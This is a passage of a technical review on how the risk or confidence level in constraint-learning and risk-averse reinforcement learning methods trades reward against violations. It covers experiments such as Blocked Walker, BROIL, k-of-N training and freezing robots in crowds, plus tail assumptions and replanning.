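Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues report that confidence levels between 70% and 80% gave the best balance between constraint violations and reward in their MuJoCo tasks. They use 70% for their main comparisons and 80% for the experiments on the amount of data. The paper shows a sweep of confidence levels for only one of the seven tasks, and 70% is the only level in the sweep that falls within that range. The range is therefore best read as their working experience with these tasks. It also depends on how much reward they were willing to give up to avoid each violation, which they don't state.

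At 70% confidence, the method had fewer violations and more reward than four other algorithms in nearly all the tasks. This is compatible with the trade-off between violations and reward, which appeared when the confidence level was varied within one method. The proposed explanation is that a cautious agent needs only small corrections early in training, whereas the other agents start out aggressive and have to unlearn that behavior.

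Two of the seven tasks use recordings of human drivers on German highways. One has a minimum distance of 20 m and the other a maximum speed of 40 m/s. The authors ran both only at 70% confidence, so they measured just one point on the frontier for a car that infers its following distance.

### Biased Pendulum

In the paper, 70% confidence means a target of fewer than 30% violations. The method met this target on every MuJoCo task except Biased Pendulum, in which a cart balances a pole for up to 100 time steps. On that task, its violation rate was still lower than the other algorithms' rates during training, but in the test phase its advantage over two of the four algorithms was not statistically significant (p = 0.068 and 0.084).

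The paper's only explanation is that the task is hard for every method of this type. Noise may be part of the reason. The reward per step is 0.1 while the cart is at x ≥ 0 and rises to 1 at x = −0.01, and the forbidden region begins at x = −0.015. The highest-reward strip of allowed positions is therefore 0.005 wide, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per step. If the noise acts on the cart's position at that scale, its standard deviation is forty times the width of the strip. Even if the agent had learned the constraint perfectly, the cart would still enter the forbidden region often unless it stayed well away from the high-reward strip. Higher confidence in the constraint would do little to prevent such violations. Varying the confidence level in this task would help test this explanation, but the paper's sweep covered only Blocked Walker.

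### Refitting at every level

The previous section's argument for a falling frontier assumed that only the risk level changes. In this method the Beta distributions change too, because the quantile is part of the training objective and each confidence level therefore produces a different network.

Refitting could in principle cancel the effect of the confidence level entirely, because the likelihood in the second step depends on the network only through φ*. If the demonstrations are most likely when φ* = 0.79 for some trajectory, a network trained at 70% confidence can reach this value with Beta(10, 2), whose 30% quantile is 0.79. A network trained at 90% confidence can reach it with Beta(16, 2), whose 10% quantile is also 0.79. The planner receives the same constraint in both cases, and the only difference is that the second network's output includes six more units of favourable evidence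 from the same demonstrations. A sufficiently flexible network would do this for every trajectory, so all confidence levels would give the same point on the frontier.

This didn't happen in the Blocked Walker sweep, so something limited the refitting. One limit comes from the tallies. If each of the 150 comparisons can add at most 1, the most favourable distribution is Beta(151, 1), and φ* can't exceed δ^(1/151), which is 0.998 at 30% confidence and 0.985 at 90%. The lowest possible cost of a trajectory is therefore about six times as high at 90%, which could matter when the budget is barely above zero. The shared weights restrict the network further, and so does the starting point, since the same random weights give a stricter constraint at a higher confidence. The paper doesn't separate these influences, and some, such as the number of training steps, are unrelated to how much the demonstrations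 reveal about the rule.

How much this matters depends on how an engineer uses the setting. An engineer who retrains the whole system for each confidence level will get the kind of curve that the authors measured. One who trains once and adjusts the level afterwards needs a different experiment, which trains the network at one level, freezes it, and retrains only the policy as the quantile changes. Running both experiments on the same demonstrations would show how much of the measured trade-off comes from uncertainty about the constraint and how much from refitting the network.

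The confidence level also applies to each trajectory separately, so the true share of people who would call a given trajectory safe is at least φ* with the stated probability. The paper makes the stronger claim that the learned constraint as a whole is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. Suppose ten routes each have an independent 10% chance of a φ* that is too lenient. The chance that at least one φ* is too lenient is 65%, and a planner that looks for reward will tend to find such a route because the lenient φ* keeps it open. The paper lists the lack of any guarantee against real violations among its method's limitations.

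### More demonstrations at a fixed level

A second set of experiments kept the confidence at 80% and varied the number of expert trajectories. In Blocked Walker, the violation rate eventually dropped below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 trajectories, and the reward rose with the number of trajectories. The other MuJoCo tasks gave similar results except for Biased Pendulum, where violations again stayed high. The Beta distributions should produce this behaviour, as in the invented table above.

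Performance improved only slightly when the number of expert trajectories rose from 300 to as many as 20,000. If uncertainty shrank with the square root of the amount of data, as in Wang and Zhou's result for unknown dynamics, that increase should have recovered slightly more reward than the increase from 100 to 300 did. Either the uncertainty about such a simple rule disappears faster, or something other than scarce data limits the policy beyond a few hundred trajectories. Computing time also grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, because the method compares every trajectory of the policy with every expert trajectory. Using 20,000 demonstrations therefore takes about 67 times as many comparisons as using 300.

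The authors also use the relationship in reverse, to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. An engineer sets a confidence level and a reward target. The method learns a constraint, trains a policy and checks its reward. If the reward falls short, the engineer collects more demonstrations and repeats the process. In Blocked Walker at 80% confidence, the authors set reward targets from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200 and recorded the smallest number of trajectories that reached each one. Higher targets needed more trajectories.

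This procedure assumes that any shortfall in reward comes from a lack of data, which is not always true. Suppose the true rule allows at most 1,800 points and the engineer asks for 2,000. However many demonstrations the engineer adds, the loop ends only if it happens to learn a constraint looser than the true one. The problem is milder when the target is reachable, but it remains. An engineer who checks the reward after every batch and stops at the first success is more likely to stop on a batch that produced a loose constraint, so the final constraint can be too loose more often than the 20% that the confidence level suggests. Learning the constraint again from a fresh set of demonstrations after stopping would reveal this.

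The paper suggests collecting more demonstrations or accepting a lower confidence when a policy earns too little reward. In Blocked Walker, both changes raised the reward, but lowering the confidence also increased violations, while with more demonstrations they stayed below the target. No experiment varied both at once. Testing a grid of confidence levels and data sizes would show whether the frontier between reward and violations flattens as demonstrations increase.

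### Later work

No replication or finer version of the sweep appears to have been published by October 2026. Later papers on learning constraints compare algorithms instead. *ILCL* (2025), a method for learning rules about the order and timing of events, includes two earlier constraint learners among its baselines and transfers the learned rules to new environments. Zhang and colleagues also tested part of their method in Blocked Half-Cheetah, which is similar to Blocked Walker, against three algorithms that take no confidence level. Neither comparison varies the agent's required confidence level.

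*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) provides a useful measure for comparing algorithms: the percentage drop in cost divided by the percentage drop in reward, both relative to an agent without constraints. Applied to confidence levels instead, this ratio would quantify the trade-off that the Blocked Walker curves show only roughly. An engineer would also need the ratio between neighbouring levels, because the ratio relative to the unconstrained agent can be good even when the last change in level gives up a lot of reward and prevents few violations.

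A finer sweep of confidence levels is feasible because the code is public, but it would be slow. The MuJoCo experiments took 80 hours on average on a machine with two data-centre GPUs. The most informative additions would be levels between 70% and 99%, at least one task in which the rule greatly reduces reward, and a version with the network frozen.

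## What happened when the CVaR level was varied?

Several experiments resemble the Blocked Walker sweep but use CVaR, and most of them concern a different kind of uncertainty. In some, the agent knows of no constraint and is unsure about its reward, while in others it faces randomness in its surroundings. Some experiments keep the CVaR level fixed and change only the weight on the CVaR term. These experiments can show whether more caution has the expected effect, but they don't measure how often an agent violates an inferred constraint.

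### Uncertain rewards: weighting the worst cases against the average

Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), the method of Brown and colleagues, starts from a posterior over reward functions. A policy has one expected return under each reward function, so 2,000 samples from the posterior give 2,000 possible returns. BROIL's objective gives weight λ to the average return and 1 − λ to the CVaR. At λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

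The linear program has three kinds of unknowns: the discounted time spent on each action in each state, a threshold σ, and one shortfall for each sampled reward function. A shortfall is the amount by which the policy's return under that reward function falls below σ, or zero if it doesn't. The program maximises λ times the average return plus (1 − λ) times the quantity σ minus the average shortfall divided by δ. This objective and the earlier condition that the time spent in each state matches the time that flows into it keep the whole problem linear. The program took about two minutes on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states.

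The experiments vary λ and hold δ fixed. In one experiment, a factory decides whether to replace parts in machines that age through four states. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost is uncertain and has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Here δ = 0.01, so the CVaR term depends on only 20 of the 2,000 sampled reward functions. At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. As λ falls, it sometimes replaces them, and at λ = 0 it always does so in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Brown and colleagues report a large gain in CVaR for a small loss of expected return, but they show this tradeoff only as a plot.

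The occasional replacements are a hedge. The return under each reward function is an average over the policy's random choices, so a factory that replaces parts in half its machines pays half of each cost. If the two costs are independent, they are rarely both extreme.

In the other experiment, a robot that is cautious about rewards sometimes enters the doubtful area. It crosses a grid of white and red cells to reach an exit. Its single demonstration stays on white cells, which suggests that red is worse but not by how much. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the robot takes a short cut through a red cell, because white cells may also carry a penalty and a detour crosses more of them. If the robot instead maximises its return relative to the demonstrator's, with the same δ and λ, it avoids red completely. The demonstrator entered only white cells, so if red carries a large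 penalty, entering a red cell leaves the robot far behind the demonstrator. As λ rises, the robot becomes more willing to take the short cut.

### Uncertain rewards: moving λ and moving δ

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements by training a neural network policy in small steps. At each step, their method estimates the current policy's return under every sampled reward function and finds the δ share of reward functions with the worst returns. It then multiplies the probability of each reward function in that share by λ + (1 − λ)/δ and the probability of each of the others by λ. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, a reward function in the tail therefore counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it.

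In one test, a simulated robot drives to a goal past gray patches that may be easy grass or hide mud. Each step on gray is worth −500 points with probability 0.05, −40 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.4, for an average of +5. (The printed formula subtracts this quantity from the reward, but the task description makes sense only if the formula adds it.) With δ = 0.04, the robot drives straight across the gray at high λ, partly avoids it at λ = 0.45, and takes a longer path almost entirely around it at low λ.

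Since only one number is uncertain in this task, the effects of λ and δ are easy to compare. The worst 4% of cases all have a value of −500, so the objective values each gray step at 505λ − 500 points, which is −273 at λ = 0.45. A robot with λ = 0 and δ = 0.1 would use almost the same value, because the worst 10% of cases average −270. Any value that some λ produces can also be produced by some δ, so in this task the two settings lead to the same set of policies. That may not hold when several things are uncertain, because CVaR alone ignores everything outside the worst δ share, while the weighted objective also counts the rest.

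Javed and colleagues comment on δ only briefly, in an appendix. They found that at δ = 0.2 and above, λ had little or no effect and the agent simply maximised its expected reward. The posteriors they used don't fully explain this.

| Task and uncertain quantity | Average | Average of the worst share at the δ used | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving robot: points per step on gray | +5 | −500 (δ = 0.04) | −135 |
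| Robot arm: points per step in a red region | +1.4 | −2 (δ = 0.1) | −1 |
| Cart balancing a pole: points per step, one unit left of centre | +0.4 | −0.2 (δ = 0.05) | −0.14 |

At δ = 0.2 and λ = 0, a perfect planner would still count the doubtful region as a loss in all three tasks. For the driving robot, the saved distance probably outweighs that loss. The penalty of −135 is the same as at δ = 0.04 and λ = 0.72, and the robot drove straight across at high λ. The level at which caution begins to matter depends on the posterior and on what the risky option offers, so an engineer shouldn't treat 0.2 as a general threshold.

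Lowering λ had the expected effect in all three tasks, with one exception. The cart and the driving robot improved their CVaR and lost expected return, and the arm entered the red region in a smaller share of episodes. The exception was the driving robot at λ = 0, which did worse on both measures than at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when only the tail counts.

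Some caution also improved the result when the posterior came from human preferences. In one task, a robot had to pick up trash and stay out of a gray border, and it learned from three pairs of demonstrations that a person had ranked. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, it collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the border. A robot trained on the average reward function collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. The average function rewarded staying in the white area about as much as collecting trash. Many individual reward functions penalised staying there, so a robot that hedged against them had to collect trash. An algorithm that applied CVaR to randomness along the trajectory, using a single learned reward, collected only 1.1 pieces. The task had no random dynamics, so the main risk was a wrong reward.

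The size of this gain is less certain than it looks in the table of results. Javed and colleagues report the best λ for this task, and an appendix gives 2.0 steps in the border for the same method after the same amount of training. The best λ also differed between tasks, at 0.8 for trash collection with δ = 0.05 and 0.3 for an Atari boxing game with δ = 0.1.

### Uncertain rewards: training against the worst k of N

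Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) varied the CVaR level in *Learning to Be Cautious*. They trained 2,000 neural networks on the same examples, each from different random starting weights, and treated each network as one candidate reward function. The agent then learned its policy in 100 rounds. In each round, the algorithm drew N networks, found the k under which the current policy did worst, and shifted the policy towards actions that scored well on average under those k.

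In k-of-N training, the ratio k/N corresponds to δ, and setting k = N makes the agent risk-neutral. The correspondence with CVaR is exact only in the limit of large N. In 1-of-20 training, all 20 draws miss the worst 5% of the posterior about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so this setting is less risk-averse than CVaR at δ = 0.05.

In the basic task, the agent earns 1 point for labelling a handwritten digit correctly, nothing for a wrong label, and 0.25 whenever it asks for help. After training, it sees pictures of clothing, for which no label is correct. With 1-of-20 training, the agent asked for help on 29% of the clothing pictures when one policy covered all of them, and on 89% when the algorithm trained on each picture separately. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on about 2%.

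The gap between 29% and 89% comes from how the algorithm picks the worst networks. When one policy serves all the pictures, a network counts among the worst only if the policy does badly under it on average over 10,000 pictures. Few networks give pessimistic predictions for all of them, so averaging hides uncertainty about individual pictures.

Caution also affected performance on familiar digits. In a harder version of the task, a correct label earns more for higher digits, a wrong one loses more, and help earns 0.05 points when a signal shows that it is available. The table gives the results on ordinary test digits with help available and separate training for each picture. The last column gives the remainder after the other two.

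| Training | k/N | Correct label | Asked for help | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-of-10 | 1 | 99.28% | 0.07% | 0.65% |
| 5-of-10 | 0.5 | 98.80% | 0.05% | 1.15% |
| 1-of-10 | 0.1 | 90.68% | 3.25% | 6.07% |
| 1-of-20 | 0.05 | 84.13% | 10.42% | 5.45% |

Lowering k/N from 1 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 reduced it by almost 15. The cautious agents, which were protecting their worst-case reward, also gave more wrong labels, probably because a wrong guess at a low digit loses fewer points in this task than a wrong guess at a high one.

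Lowering k/N produced caution only when the networks had enough data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the basic task with slightly noisy rewards and different amounts of training data. With 10% of the digits, lower ratios again led to more requests for help on unfamiliar pictures, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. With 1%, or 600 digits, lower ratios produced no extra caution on those pictures. The networks hadn't learned that asking for help always gives about the same reward, so asking looked as risky as any other action.

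A small driving game comes closest to measuring a violation rate. The car earns a point for each space it advances and loses points for driving into a ditch or hitting an obstacle, with larger losses at higher speed. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches; afterwards they also appear on the road. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained policies with N = 20 and k = 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, while the policies that ignored risk almost always drove at full speed. The paper plots these results but does not give the values in its text. Some of the 2,000 networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and those networks dominated the worst cases.

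Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied the same training to a plant-watering robot that sees its rewards in only half of a garden. There it learns that watering ordinary plants is good and watering cacti is bad. The other half contains ordinary plants, cacti and several new kinds of plant. A robot with a single reward model watered one new kind 4.0 times per episode. With 500 reward models, the 5-of-10 policy watered it about 0.8 times and the 1-of-10 policy slightly less.

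Nearly all of the change came between the single model and k/N = 0.5, and lowering the ratio to 0.1 added little. Some of the change may come from switching to 500 models rather than from caution, because the comparison has no 10-of-10 policy to isolate that effect. Both cautious policies also watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model robot, by about 30% in the half with rewards, which caution doesn't explain. The figure of 4.0 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0.

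### Random dynamics

Xu and Liu infer a constraint, but their CVaR level applies to random outcomes. Their agent trains a network to predict the distribution of a trip's total cost, not just its average, and must keep the average of the worst δ share within the budget ε. The reward is still an ordinary average, so the level applies only to the cost.

When the cost is 1 for a trip that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, limiting CVaR is equivalent to setting a smaller budget for the average cost. If a violation has probability p, and p is at most δ, the CVaR of the cost is p/δ. At Xu and Liu's level of 0.25, this is 4p, so the limit CVaR ≤ ε is the same as p ≤ ε/4. The level has a separate effect when violations differ in size. For example, a policy that costs 1 on every trip and a policy that costs 10 on one trip in ten both average 1, but at δ = 0.25 their CVaRs are 1 and 4.

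The level also influences which constraint the agent learns, because it acts partly as an assumption about how cautious the experts were. Xu and Liu argue that human experts are often risk-averse, so an agent that considers only the average cost can't reproduce their behaviour. Suppose drivers keep 40 m because the car ahead sometimes brakes without warning, although the rule requires only 30 m. An agent that plans on the average cost would follow more closely than the drivers and then infer that the rule forbids those shorter distances. An agent with the drivers' level would keep 40 m under the 30 m rule and have no reason to tighten it. An agent with a stricter level would keep more than 40 m and might infer a rule that is too loose.

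In environments with random dynamics, Xu and Liu's full method earned more reward without violations and broke the constraint less often than other constraint-learning algorithms. The method also generates extra training trajectories, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the CVaR constraint contributed.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* assumes known constraints and applies CVaR to single time steps instead of whole trips. Leaving discounting aside, a car that speeds throughout one trip in twenty and a car that speeds for 5% of every trip spend the same share of time speeding. A limit on the worst steps treats them the same, but a limit on the worst trips is stricter on the first car. The method replaces each reward r with t − max(t − r, 0)/δ, where t is a threshold that the algorithm also optimises. At δ = 0.1, each point below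 the threshold counts ten times.

### From uncertain rewards to inferred constraints

Some of these findings should carry over to an inferred constraint, because they depend on how the planner uses its posterior and not on what the posterior describes. For example, applying the level to each situation separately makes the agent much more cautious than applying it to an average over situations, and a lower level helps only if the agent has learned which option is safe. The specific levels don't carry over, because the same δ affects a reward penalty and a constraint differently.

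The earlier two-route robot shows why, with its short cut worth 10 points, its detour worth 6 and a probability of 0.08 that the rule forbids the short cut. Suppose that instead of planning under a chance constraint, the robot expects to lose w points with probability 0.08 if it takes the short cut, and maximises the CVaR of its reward. The short cut is then worth

10 − w · min(1, 0.08/δ),

and the robot takes it when this exceeds 6.

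| How the robot treats the possible rule | Risk levels at which it takes the short cut |
|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 0.08 and above |
| Penalty of 3 points | All levels |
| Penalty of 5 points | Above 0.1 |
| Penalty of 20 points | Above 0.4 |
| Penalty of 60 points | None |

With a penalty, the effect of the CVaR level depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is small enough, the robot takes the short cut however cautious it is, and if the loss is large enough, the robot avoids the short cut even when it ignores risk. The results of varying δ in a reward-learning experiment therefore depend on the assumed losses as well as the agent's uncertainty. A chance constraint doesn't require an assumed loss, because it depends only on the probability that the rule exists.

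A penalty also lets the agent weigh one uncertainty against another. Brown and colleagues' robot entered a red cell at λ = 0 because it was also unsure about the white ones. If it had instead inferred a rule against red cells, with the rewards known, it would have had to go around them at any δ below the probability of that rule.

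## What happens at the two extremes?

A car that plans at δ = 0 has to respect every rule to which its posterior gives any probability, however small, and at δ = 1 it can ignore them all. Few engineers would choose either setting, but many would choose 1% or 0.1%. At levels that low, the demonstrations often influence the car's behaviour less than the modelling choices do.

### What near-paralysis looks like

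Brown and colleagues warn that an agent which optimises only for improbable bad outcomes can behave absurdly, like a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They did not test this example, but the wet-road posterior from the first section shows how it could happen. To merge, the car needs its minimum distance both ahead and behind, plus about 5 m for itself. If the gaps in the busy lane follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 m, the car waits on average for 4 or 5 gaps at δ = 0.5, 9 at δ = 0.1, 17 at δ = 0.05 and about 65 at δ = 0. If the strictest candidate, which has a probability of only 3%, required 100 m instead of 60 m, the car at δ = 0 would wait for more than 900 gaps.

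Some agents can ask for help instead of waiting. Mohammedalamen and colleagues studied such agents in an image-labelling task with uncertain rewards. The most cautious agent asked for help on 68% of unfamiliar letters but only 2% of familiar digits. The letters it labelled mostly looked like digits, such as o, s and z. Its caution was selective because asking for help always earned a small, known reward. Without such an option, an agent may have no safe action.

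An agent that tries to respect every constraint it considers possible may have no allowed policy at all. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) note that satisfying every constraint consistent with the demonstrations is impossible in most realistic cases. In one of their tests, a four-rotor drone carrying a payload of unknown weight has 30 time steps to pass an obstacle of unknown size and reach its goal, and no path does this while respecting every candidate constraint. Their planner therefore looks for the smallest risk level δ at which a plan exists. It averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 9.10 for a planner that avoided only the areas certain to be forbidden. The test constraints came from the same set of candidates that the planner used, so this result concerns the planning and not the accuracy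 of the inferred set.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues' method can also leave the agent with no allowed policy. With 150 demonstrations, the feasibility score φ* can't exceed δ^(1/151), so a cost budget of 0.02 would rule out every trajectory at any confidence level (1 − δ) above about 95%. With 1,000 demonstrations, this would happen only once δ fell to about 2 in a billion.

### The freezing robot

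Robotics researchers have studied over-caution for longer, usually in cases where the robot is uncertain about how people will move rather than about a rule. Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. When a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman (2013) adds in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a feasible path usually exists.

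Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty about where people will go had little to do with the robot freezing. This uncertainty does grow with time. If the robot predicts each person separately, the areas where they might be expand until together they block every route. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) goes further, arguing that even a robot that knew everyone's exact path would freeze if its model left out how people and robots make room for each other. A robot that treats the paths in a dense crowd as fixed may find no gap to pass through. Raising δ does little in that case, because the model gives every route a high probability of collision.

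Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, where a robot had to travel 6 m through a lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria on each of 488 runs. A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of a person and neither was moving to avoid a collision. A planner that predicted people independently was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, while one that modelled cooperation was unsafe in 19% of its 108. The independent planner had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so it cautiously crept along the walls, which was less safe because the robot couldn't steer precisely enough there.

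The same experiment included a simpler planner that moved straight ahead and rejected any speed whose probability of collision exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to be as aggressive as possible without causing accidents. The robot was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin.

A robot can still freeze when it has accurate information about the people around it. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, gave a standard geometric planner the true position and velocity of every pedestrian in a simulated 3 m by 3 m area. As the crowd grew from 11 to 21 people, the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%, and the robot froze more often. A learned policy's success rate fell only from 96.2% to 86.4%, and it was stationary less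 than 1% of the time. Its training reward included a penalty for being close to people, which the researchers scaled down in denser crowds so that it wouldn't grow with the number of people nearby. Without this scaling, the policy succeeded in 80.4% of episodes with 21 people. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduced freezing by having the robot follow groups of pedestrians going in a compatible direction.

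### Steep or gentle, depending on the axis

Even with a correct model, it is hard to judge how sensitive an agent is to δ when δ is small. For the robot near the edge, the slope of the frontier, 2/φ(z(δ)), is about 11 m per unit of δ at δ = 0.1, 75 m at δ = 0.01 and 594 m at δ = 0.001. Plotted against δ, the curve is nearly vertical close to zero.

The same curve looks gentle on a logarithmic axis. Cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.01 shortens the robot's path by 2.1 m, cutting it to 0.001 shortens it by another 1.5 m, and cutting it to 0.0001 by another 1.3 m. For small δ, φ(z) is roughly δ|z|, so as δ falls, the slope in δ grows almost as fast as 1/δ, while the slope in log δ slowly shrinks.

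Each axis suits a different decision. An engineer choosing between 1% and 0.1% needs to know that the stricter level reduces reward by 1.5 m. Someone deciding whether the extra caution is worthwhile needs to know the distance lost per violation avoided. Across many robots with independent posteriors, this is about 11 m at δ = 0.1 and about 594 m at δ = 0.001.

### Tails that rest on assumptions

The robot does not move at all once δ falls to about 3 in 10 million, because its stopping point is then zero. That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the posterior is normal. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped and can have the same mean of 10 m and standard deviation of 2 m, but its tails are heavier. By Cantelli's inequality, which makes no assumption about shape, the probability that a quantity falls k or more standard deviations below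 its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²).

| Assumption about the posterior | Stop at δ = 0.1 | Stop at δ = 0.01 | Stop at δ = 0.001 | Robot stays at the start below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.44 m | 5.35 m | 3.82 m | 3 in 10 million |
| Student's t | 8.11 m | 4.76 m | 0 m | 1 in 600 |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 4.00 m | 0 m | 0 m | 1 in 26 |

The robot with the Student's t posterior goes further than the one with the normal posterior at δ = 0.1, but doesn't move at δ = 0.001. An engineer could hardly tell from a moderate number of demonstrations which of the two shapes is right, because they differ mainly in cases that almost never occur.

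*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) measured how wrong the normal assumption can be when the constraint is known and the costs are random. The trained policies had to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit below 2%. In two simulated tasks, a normal distribution with the policies' own mean and standard deviation predicted violation rates of around 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The real rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher, or roughly 0.1% and 1%. Both were below 2% because the policies used Cantelli's inequality, which reduced their reward somewhat.

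For inferred constraints, the tail of the posterior often comes from the prior. In the 2020 study by Chou and colleagues, the demonstrations are equally likely under every constraint consistent with them, so the posterior is the prior with the inconsistent candidates removed. Suppose the wet-road demonstrations rule out only minimum gaps above 60 m. With a uniform prior between 20 m and 60 m, the car keeps 56 m at δ = 0.1. With the same demonstrations and a prior that starts at 20 m and falls by a factor of e every 5 m, it keeps about 32 m.

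Planners usually work with a finite number of samples from the posterior, which adds a further error. With 100 samples, CVaR at δ = 0.01 uses only the worst one, so in the edge example the robot would stop at the nearest of its 100 sampled edges. That stopping point averages 4.98 m, with a standard deviation of 0.86 m across sets of samples, while the exact posterior gives 4.67 m. In 37% of cases, all 100 samples miss the nearest 1% of possible edges (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At δ = 0.1, CVaR averages ten samples and the standard deviation is about 0.4 m.

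*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) states the limit for random quantities in general. With N samples, no method can guarantee with high confidence a violation probability of 1/N or less without much stronger assumptions about the distribution. In the paper's experiments, the violation probability of plans optimised on the samples eventually stopped falling, however high a cost the planner was allowed. For levels below 1/N, the paper suggests fixing the cost instead and minimising the probability of violation. For example, an engineer could let the robot give up at most 4 m and have it find the safest plan within that allowance.

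Drawing more samples takes little compute when the posterior has a formula, but a lot when each sample is a separately trained neural network. In either case, more samples only improve the estimate of the posterior's tail, and if that tail comes from the prior, they don't bring it closer to the true constraints.

### Long tasks

In a long task, a mild risk setting can become extreme. Several constraint-learning methods score the feasibility of a trajectory as the product of its steps' scores. A score of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps gives 0.37 for the whole trajectory, while 0.9999 gives 0.90. A network error of less than 0.001 per step can therefore make an acceptable trajectory look mostly forbidden. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* notes that a single unfamiliar step can also bring the cost of the entire trajectory close to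 1 and make the agent very conservative.

The doubts at all 1,000 steps may concern a single rule, as with the robot that waits at its stopping point. The true probability that the trajectory obeys that rule may then be close to 0.999, but the planner calculates a cost of 0.63.

*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) describes a similar decay for agents that are unsure of their own position. The probability that every step is safe falls as the planning horizon grows, so the same requirement becomes harder to meet. The paper proposes limiting the risk at each step instead. This lets the agent keep moving but no longer fixes the total risk. A limit of 0.1% per step allows up to a 63% chance of a violation over 1,000 independent steps.

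Replanning can loosen a limit in the same way. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives the example of a car with two curves ahead and a 10% limit on its probability of crashing. The first plan is to use the whole 10% on taking the first curve fast, then take the second carefully. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner starts again with a new 10% and speeds up for the second, which brings the total crash probability to 19%.

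The same mistake is possible with an inferred constraint. Suppose the robot near the edge stops at 7.44 m, finds that it hasn't fallen, removes every edge position nearer than that from its posterior and plans again at δ = 0.1. It will then drive to 8.24 m. If it keeps going without falling, it will be at 9.20 m after four rounds and 10.78 m after ten, which is beyond its original best estimate of where the edge is. The total risk of falling over those ten rounds is 65%. Each update follows Bayes' rule correctly, but the robot is applying to each round a risk limit that the engineer meant for the whole trip.

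### Jumps

When the posterior has only a few candidates, the policy changes in jumps as δ varies, as in the two-route example. The car on the wet road keeps 40 m at δ = 0.03 but 60 m at δ = 0.029, and lowering δ any further has no effect. An engineer who tested only 0.02 and 0.01 would wrongly conclude that the car is insensitive to the risk level.

Sampling replaces any posterior with a finite set of possibilities, so different risk levels can produce the same plan. With 100 equally weighted samples, any chance constraint with δ below 0.01 requires the agent to satisfy all 100, so settings of 0.5% and one in a million give the same plan. Brown and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid task with uncertain rewards, where varying the weight on average return over its whole range produced only a few distinct policies.

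### Exploiting gaps at the permissive end

The effect of δ = 1 depends on how risk is defined. With a chance constraint, it removes the limit entirely, so the car tailgates and the robot drives over the edge. CVaR still requires the agent to satisfy the constraint on average, so the robot stops at 10 m, where there is a 50% chance it has crossed the edge.

A permissive agent can also break the rule more often than its model predicts, because optimisation leads it to the places where the model is wrong. Suppose a map has 1,000 places, and a rule forbids 50 of them, all among the 100 most rewarding. This is plausible because people seldom need rules against things that nobody wants to do. The agent correctly infers 40 of the prohibitions and misses the other ten. If it visits places at random from the 960 it believes are allowed, it breaks the rule about once in 100 visits. If it chooses only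 among the 100 most rewarding places, it breaks the rule about once in six visits, because it believes 60 of them are allowed and ten of those are forbidden.

A lower δ helps if the agent is unsure about the places it misjudged. If the posterior gives each of the ten missed prohibitions a probability of 20%, a chance constraint keeps the agent away from them at δ = 0.1 but not at δ = 0.3. If the posterior gives them a probability near zero, no practical risk level will help.

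Methods that combine reward and feasibility in a single score are especially prone to unsafe behaviour. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* notes that highly rewarding steps with a feasibility score near 0.5 can draw the agent into it. In the likelihood these methods use, a trajectory's weight is exp(r) times its feasibility, so a reward of ln 2, about 0.69 points, offsets a 50% chance that a step is forbidden. That penalty is a very small deterrent in a task worth a thousand points or more.

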